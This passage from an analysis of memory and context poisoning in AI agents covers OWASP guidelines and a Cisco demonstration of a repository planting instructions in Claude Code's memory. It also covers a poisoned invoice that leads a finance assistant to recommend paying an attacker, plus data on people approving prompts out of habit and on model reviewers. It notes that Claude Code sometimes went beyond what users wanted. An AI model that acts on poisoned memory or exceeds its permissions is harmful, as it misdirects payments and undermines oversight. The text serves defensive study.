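OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes memory and context poisoning among the ten main risks for agents (OWASP, 2025). It treats memory as something to protect like a password. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida goes through OWASP's nine guidelines for this risk, which include human review of high-risk actions. Other guidelines call for scanning new entries before saving them, recording sources, keeping users' memories separate, and not feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory. They also call for snapshots that allow a rollback and expiry dates for unverified entries.

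Under the guideline closest to the Harlow case, the system should have two factors before it uses a high-impact memory, such as a good provenance score and a mark showing that a person has verified the memory. With this rule, the assistant couldn't pay 9023 based on the email alone.

Velida's sample code accepts a message without human verification if it is less than 24 hours old, and gives every message full trust unless the developer sets a lower score. By default, a poisoned message would therefore pass both tests on the day it arrived. Velida suggests the code for a personal health-tracking agent and has not put it into use.

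OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers showed a malicious code repository could plant lasting instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent offered to install packages the project needed, and once the developer agreed, hidden code altered the agent's memory and settings. Anthropic has since closed the route by which those memories reached the agent's most trusted instructions. The developer approved the installation without seeing the change to memory, so a review of memory has to show the change itself.

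### What users can see and correct in ChatGPT

Most people who use an agent with memory rely on the controls in the product. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its answers, which users can correct by typing or by highlighting a passage. A list of sources below some answers shows which past chat, saved memory, file or connected email contributed. Users can open a source, delete a saved memory, or mark a source as not relevant. The controls vary by plan and region.

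OpenAI warns that the summary omits some details and the source list may leave out some of what shaped an answer. Apart from turning memory off or using a temporary chat, the controls it describes mostly apply after ChatGPT has remembered something, so they are closer to reviewing memories when they are used or at intervals than to approving them before they are saved.

Removing a false belief can also take several steps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original source. Deleting either a chat or the memory saved from it leaves the other in place, so to remove the information fully, the user has to delete both and then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If the September email had reached ChatGPT through a connected Gmail account, ChatGPT could still find the email after the user deleted the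 saved number.

Claude Code keeps some of its memory in text files that developers can read and edit. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a file shows what the agent has been told but not which parts it followed. One developer they interviewed about another coding agent, Codex, found over a thousand lines in its memory list.

### Approving out of habit

People who approve many requests may stop reading them, as Willison warned. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

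An experiment in the same post gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts.

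If reviewers of memory did no better, catching 13.6% of the flagged poison, they would stop 12% of all the poison in the weekly example instead of 72%. Reviewing more updates could even let more poison through. Someone who checked only the 12 flagged updates and caught 17% of the poison in them would stop 15% overall, while someone who checked all 200 and caught 5% would stop 5%.

People look more closely at some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests asking less often, and about larger decisions. The form of the question may also help. If the assistant asks the reviewer to type the account number that Harlow gives over the phone, the reviewer can't just click "approve". Munirathinam plans a study of 10 to 20 operators to test whether showing the difference between old and new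 entries helps, but there is no evidence yet from users of that system.

### Falsehoods that look right

A careful reviewer can still approve a false account number, because nothing about 9023 looks wrong. In an OWASP attack scenario retold by Auth0, similar to the Harlow case, a finance assistant reads a poisoned supplier invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. A manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment. OWASP lists a separate risk for confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions.

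It may therefore be safer to show the reviewer the old value, the new value and their sources, without the agent's argument for the change. Anthropic made a similar choice for the model that checks Claude Code's actions. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision.

Some evidence suggests that an entry's origin is more useful than its content for finding plausible falsehoods. Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and tested ways to remove them. The scoring rewarded removing the harmful entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the harmful ones from coming back. Doing nothing or wiping everything scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods, while the content detectors from Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036. Help Net Security's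 *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes that tool as a layer that screens everything an agent reads from or writes to memory. The comparison favours judging entries by origin, because Munirathinam wrote both the test and the memory system, and the detectors look mainly for injected commands and leaked secrets.

Every automatic method failed when a useful memory from a trusted source contained a harmful instruction, because deleting the instruction meant deleting the whole memory. Munirathinam's tool sets such memories aside for a person, who could keep the useful part.

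### When the user is mistaken

The reviewer is often the user, who can be wrong. If the user misreads a digit and tells the assistant that Harlow's account ends in 4471, the Tracer gives this claim the highest evidence level, 1.00. With default settings and neutral trust, the new claim scores 0.83 against the contract's 0.42 and replaces it at once. Verifying that a message came from the user shows only who sent it, not whether its content is right. Microsoft's promotional buttons exploited the same gap, since their requests reached the assistant through the user's own account.

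Asking the same user to approve the change wouldn't help much, because the user would be checking their own claim. The assistant could show the user the contract line containing 4417 and ask which number is right. For a large payment, a colleague could check the number, as many companies already require for bank transfers. This takes more work, but the basic rule justifies it when c is close to zero for the user and much higher for the colleague.

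### Privacy

A reviewer may have to read information that the user never meant to share with colleagues, and logs make this harder to avoid. Munirathinam's system records every search of the memory as well as every change, and its review page currently uses one shared access token instead of separate permissions for each reviewer.

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed, partly to protect private data. This conflicts with keeping rejected claims so that the assistant recognises 9023 if the thief tries again. A company can reduce the conflict by keeping only the rejected number, its source and the reason for rejecting it, and deleting the rest of the message. It can also let payment reviewers see only bank details. OpenAI compromises by keeping logs of deleted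 saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

### Models as reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check by a language model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to use, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of that gap.

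The check did worse in an earlier test on real actions, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It usually recognised that a missed action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

These results also come from judging commands. A model can often tell from a command's text that it deletes a database, but it can't tell from the claim "Harlow's account ends in 9023" whether the number is right. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a model judging which claims to admit to memory accepted true and false ones at similar rates.

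A model may be more useful for choosing which updates a person should review. If the filter in the weekly example flagged 0.4% of honest updates instead of 5%, and still flagged 90% of poisoned ones, the reviewer would see fewer than three updates a week, and about 69% of them would be poisoned. The reviewer would then have time to phone the supplier about each one.
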